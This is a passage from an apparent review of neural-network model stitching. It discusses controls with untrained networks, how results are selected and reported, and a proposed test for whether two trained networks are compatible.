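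If the target also responds to x′ as it does to x, the layer learns much the same map as usual. But if the source detects only the coloured pixel, x′ can be noise that contains the right pixel. The target's response to that noise has little to do with the category, so the layer learns a useless map.

With this method, agreement between the pixel-based hybrid and its target quickly fell to chance. Joining the target to itself gave the highest agreement, followed by joining it to a copy trained from another seed, and then to a network trained mostly without labels. Athanasiadis and colleagues found similar patterns in other convolutional networks and in vision transformers.

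They acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity to check the test against, and they tried it only on image classifiers. The test may also be stricter than an engineer needs, because two networks could agree on every photograph they will ever receive and still respond differently to artificial noise.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, also points out that a one-way stitching layer can use information in the source's activations that has no effect on the source's own behaviour. Grant instead swaps part of the activity between two networks in both directions and checks whether each network's behaviour changes as predicted. If one network has counted three objects and the other five, swapping the counts should make each continue from the other's number. Most of the tests used small networks trained on counting tasks, but the same method could show whether the two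 halves of a larger hybrid use information in the same way.

### Untrained networks as controls

If a hybrid works as well with a random-weight source as with a trained one, its success does not depend on what the source learned. Bansal and colleagues used random early layers as a control of this kind. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* suggests using an untrained source to measure how much unwanted learning the stitching layer does.

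The control works only on tasks that are hard enough, because random layers can leave simple categories well separated even though they scramble the image. When Smith and colleagues put linear probes on untrained ResNet-18s, the probes identified plain colours with 100% accuracy at every position. Even on greyscale digits, they reached 97.9% before the first block and 82.9% at the end.

So it is not surprising that an untrained source also reached 100% when it supplied plain colours to the greyscale digit network. In a VGG19, another convolutional network, accuracy did fall with depth when only the digit's shape was useful. A trained source may be perfectly good even if it does no better than an untrained one on an easy task, because such a task can't show the difference between them.

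Replacing the target with an untrained network would test the other half of the hybrid. If a frozen random tail did as well as the trained one, the target's learned layers would be adding nothing to the hybrid's performance. This control matters most near the end of the network, where the birdsong calculation shows that even a random final layer is enough for a hybrid to work.

Csiszárik and colleagues report that a "randomly initialized CelebA network" reuses features from an ImageNet network with a relative loss of only 3%. "Randomly initialized" evidently refers to the weights from which training started, since their set-up specifies a target trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. The result is about two trained networks with different data and tasks, so it is not such a control.

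The 3% loss is also larger than it sounds. On CelebA, always giving the more common answer scores 80.5%, the intact target scores 91.9% and the hybrid scores about 89.1%. The hybrid therefore makes about a third more errors than the target and keeps about three quarters of the target's advantage over that baseline.

That join came after the last of the network's nine main blocks, with almost nothing left but the classifier. A join after the third block is much better evidence of compatibility, because six of the target's blocks still follow it. There the relative loss was 0.6% after task training and 2.3% with a least-squares map. The least-squares hybrid kept about four fifths of the target's advantage over guessing, and fitting its map required no labels. This suggests that even networks trained for quite different tasks share early features.

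### Failure can mislead too

A failed hybrid has its own ambiguity. Bansal and colleagues define the stitching penalty in terms of the best layer that the chosen type allows:

penalty = min over S of error(T ∘ S ∘ H) − error(target)

Training finds one possible S, which may not be the best, so the measured penalty can be higher than the true penalty but not lower, apart from sampling error in the test set.

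A hybrid's accuracy can depend heavily on the stitching layer's starting weights. When Smith and colleagues stitched noise clusters into one VGG19, different starting weights for the same stitching layer gave accuracies between 40% and 80%. Csiszárik and colleagues trained 50 stitching layers from random starts and 50 from least-squares maps. Some of the random starts got stuck at poor solutions, while the least-squares starts did consistently well.

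Changing the training goal can also make a failed join work. Least-squares maps ruined accuracy at several joins between two ResNet-20s, but training on the task, starting from those maps, brought it close to the original. Athanasiadis and colleagues found the reverse for some joins trained on adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes. Training the layer to reproduce the target's final answers failed, but training it to match the target's activations worked. In the foundation models, final feature matching fixed an early join that had failed with task training alone. Traft's non-linear adapters also connected layers that a linear map couldn't.

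Repeating a failed run helps, but a few repeats aren't enough. If one random start in five succeeds, five independent runs will all fail about 33% of the time. With 14 runs, that chance falls to about 4%.

Balogh and Jelasity argue that task training is still suitable for showing a lack of similarity. This makes sense, because a method that can join such different layers should rarely fail when a good match exists. But the argument holds only if the search was thorough, with several starting points and more than one training goal. Even then, a failure rules out only the type of stitching layer tested.

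### Which pairs get tested and reported

Engineers want hybrids that work, so they have good reason to choose promising pairs and discard the rest. SN-Net used anchors that were expected to fit, while DeRy and StitchLLM filtered their candidates. These results show that good hybrids exist, but the success rate for random pairs could be much lower.

Suppose the accuracies of frozen hybrids are normally distributed, with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 25 will then average about 70%, although the typical hybrid still scores about 60%. DeRy's ablation shows that this kind of selection can matter in practice, since cutting networks at random and then choosing among 25 trained hybrids did as well as the full method.

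The choice of blocks probably matters less when all of a hybrid's weights are fine-tuned. KLAS chose its blocks more carefully than SN-Net, but this made little difference after fine-tuning. Frozen hybrids vary more in performance, so a paper that reports only its best one leaves out more of the evidence.

A large number of hybrids can also look like more evidence than it is. SN-Net's 68 DeiT hybrids come from just two pairs of closely related models, so they test many joins but very few combinations of independently trained networks. A hundred more hybrids of DeiT-S and DeiT-B would be little evidence of how well either fits a model from another laboratory.

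Selection also affects the sceptics' evidence. Smith and colleagues need only one misleading success to prove that stitching can mislead, but their examples don't show how often this happens when engineers join ordinary image models.

### A test that would support a claim of compatibility

An engineer would have to meet several conditions to show that two networks are compatible and not just useful together. Each condition rules out another explanation for a good result.

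| Condition | What it checks | Work that meets it, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen blocks | Whether the blocks fit without adapting | DeRy's frozen runs, ReStNet, StitchLLM, the foundation-model hybrids |
| Small stitching layer of stated size, first fitted without labels | Whether the layer has learned the task | The hospital networks; Balogh and Jelasity's direct matching |
| Untrained source | Whether the source's training matters | Bansal and colleagues; Smith and colleagues |
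| Untrained target | Whether the tail's training matters | SN-Net tried untrained anchors, but froze nothing |
| Self-stitch control | What the extra layer adds by itself | Smith and colleagues; the foundation-model hybrids |
| All pairs reported | Whether success is typical | Balogh and Jelasity; ten of twelve foundation-model combinations |
| Behaviour beyond accuracy | Whether the hybrid uses similar evidence | Athanasiadis and colleagues; in part, the RWKV and Pythia hybrids |

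The engineer should choose the models and the depths of the joins before seeing any results. Six models give 30 ordered pairs, and joining each pair at three depths makes 90 hybrids. The engineer should test each hybrid with a least-squares map, then with a stitching layer trained to match the target's later activations, and finally after training on the task. Reporting all three results would show how much of the final accuracy depended on labels.

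This needn't take much compute for small models, but a thorough study can require a lot. Balogh and Jelasity fitted about 40,000 stitching layers and used more than one and a half years of GPU time, including preliminary experiments.

The controls make the accuracy figures easier to interpret. One possible scale is

share recovered = (hybrid − untrained source) / (self-stitch − untrained source)

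If accuracy is 74% for the hybrid, 50% with an untrained source and 80% for the self-stitched target, the hybrid recovers 24 of the 30 points between the two controls, or 0.8. If the untrained source scores nearly as well as the self-stitched target, as with the plain colours, that gap is too close to zero to divide by, and the engineer needs a harder task. The self-stitched network must also match the intact target, and the foundation models' controls at layer 6 didn't.

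The simplest measure of behaviour beyond accuracy is agreement with the target on individual images. Two networks that are each right on 800 of 1,000 images could make the same 200 mistakes or have no mistakes in common. Athanasiadis and colleagues compare the full set of probabilities for each image, which also reveals changes in confidence.

The engineer should also plant a misleading cue. Athanasiadis and colleagues added coloured pixels that neither network had seen in training, then trained the stitching layer on the marked images. They compared how often the hybrid agreed with its target on test images marked the same way and on images where they had moved the pixels between categories. Any drop in agreement shows how far the layer has learned to use the pixels. With ordinary stitching, the layer learned to use them to some extent under every training goal they tried. With language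 models, the engineer could plant a word that gives away the answer, then move it to questions where it suggests the wrong one.

None of the engineering systems meets all the conditions, though Mai and colleagues' foundation-model experiments come closest. Their joins at layer 14 would be good places to add untrained networks and planted cues, because much of the target remains at that point.
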